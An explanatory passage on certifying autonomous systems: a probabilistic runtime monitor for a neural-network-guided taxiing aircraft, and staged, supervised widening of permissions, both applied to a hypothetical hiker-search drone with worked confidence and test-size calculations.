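They tried the idea on a simulated uncrewed aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the line. A separate monitor divides the runway's width into nine strips and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each. It updates these probabilities from the previous ones, the network's latest estimates, the new image, and a check for images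 unlike the training data. Confidence in the claim is

Σ (probability of each strip within 2 metres of the centre line).

In one test this came to about 95 per cent. The monitor also forecasts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead. If the probability that the aircraft is outside the limit reaches 30 per cent, the claim no longer holds. The system converts the confidence into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

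The monitor was most useful when the network was unreliable. In overcast conditions around noon, a network trained in clear weather recognised only 1 per cent of the cases where the aircraft was outside the limit. The monitor recognised 99 per cent of them, but it also rejected the claim in 20 per cent of the cases where the aircraft was inside the limit. In clear weather late in the morning, the monitor recognised only 80 per cent of the cases where the aircraft was outside the limit.

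These results come from simulated taxiing at constant speed, and Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive. They left the reliability of the monitor's software for later work. The monitor was trained on simulated images, so it could suffer from distribution shift too.

For the hiker search, a simple version could estimate whether the camera can see well enough. Suppose the operator is 95 per cent sure at take-off that it can. A warning for unusual images then goes off, which happens 5 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent of the time in fog. The confidence falls to

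(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 61 per cent.

Under the aircraft's 30 per cent limit on doubt, the drone would stop searching and return. The service would record the ground as unsearched, since not seeing anyone in fog is weak evidence that nobody is there.

### Widening permission in stages

In task-based certification, testers approve a system for particular tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, so a rescue service doesn't have to approve every use of the drone at once. The Department of Defense guidebook compares this to how human operators qualify during training. It warns that realistic test scenarios take time and expertise to develop, and that some of the scoring is subjective.

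In a 2015 study for the University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI), Sivak and Schoettle accepted the idea of a provisional licence that would bar a car from driving at night or in snow. The manufacturer could get a full licence after improving the car and passing an unrestricted test, but not through daylight driving alone.

Porter and colleagues' version, graded fielding, widens permission by allowing riskier tasks and by reducing supervision. In their example, an autonomous fighter aircraft first gets permission only for reconnaissance. On those flights it records what it would have done in an electronic attack. If the recorded decisions are good enough, it may carry out such attacks, but at first a human must approve each one.

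For the hiker search, suppose the operator must initially approve every decision to leave a gully, and the service wants to let the drone decide for itself. On each search, before the operator answers, the drone records when it would have left. Two experts later use rules written in advance to judge whether that decision was acceptable. They count only the first decision from each search, because later ones share the same light and weather.

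The service wants 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of these decisions are acceptable. That takes 59 searches with no bad decision, or 93 with at most one. A drone that makes acceptable decisions 99 per cent of the time would pass the shorter test only 55 per cent of the time and the longer test 76 per cent of the time, so the service chooses the longer one.

At two searches a week, the stage lasts 47 weeks. If each search needs an hour of the operator's full attention and half an hour from each expert, the stage requires 186 hours of work. Running ten staged searches a week would shorten it to ten weeks, but volunteers posing as lost hikers may be easier to find than real ones.

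These records are open-loop evidence, so when the drone starts to leave gullies by itself, the operator should still watch and be ready to take over. Night searches would need a separate stage with night flights.

Updates can also invalidate earlier evidence. If developers retrain the detector after 60 searches, they could use conservative Bayesian inference to give those searches some weight, but only if they have good evidence that the update did no harm. Porter and colleagues also call for retesting approved skills if a change could affect them.

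The service should be as ready to restrict what the drone may do without approval as to expand it. For example, it could decide in advance that if the drone leaves two gullies too early in a month, the operator goes back to approving every departure.
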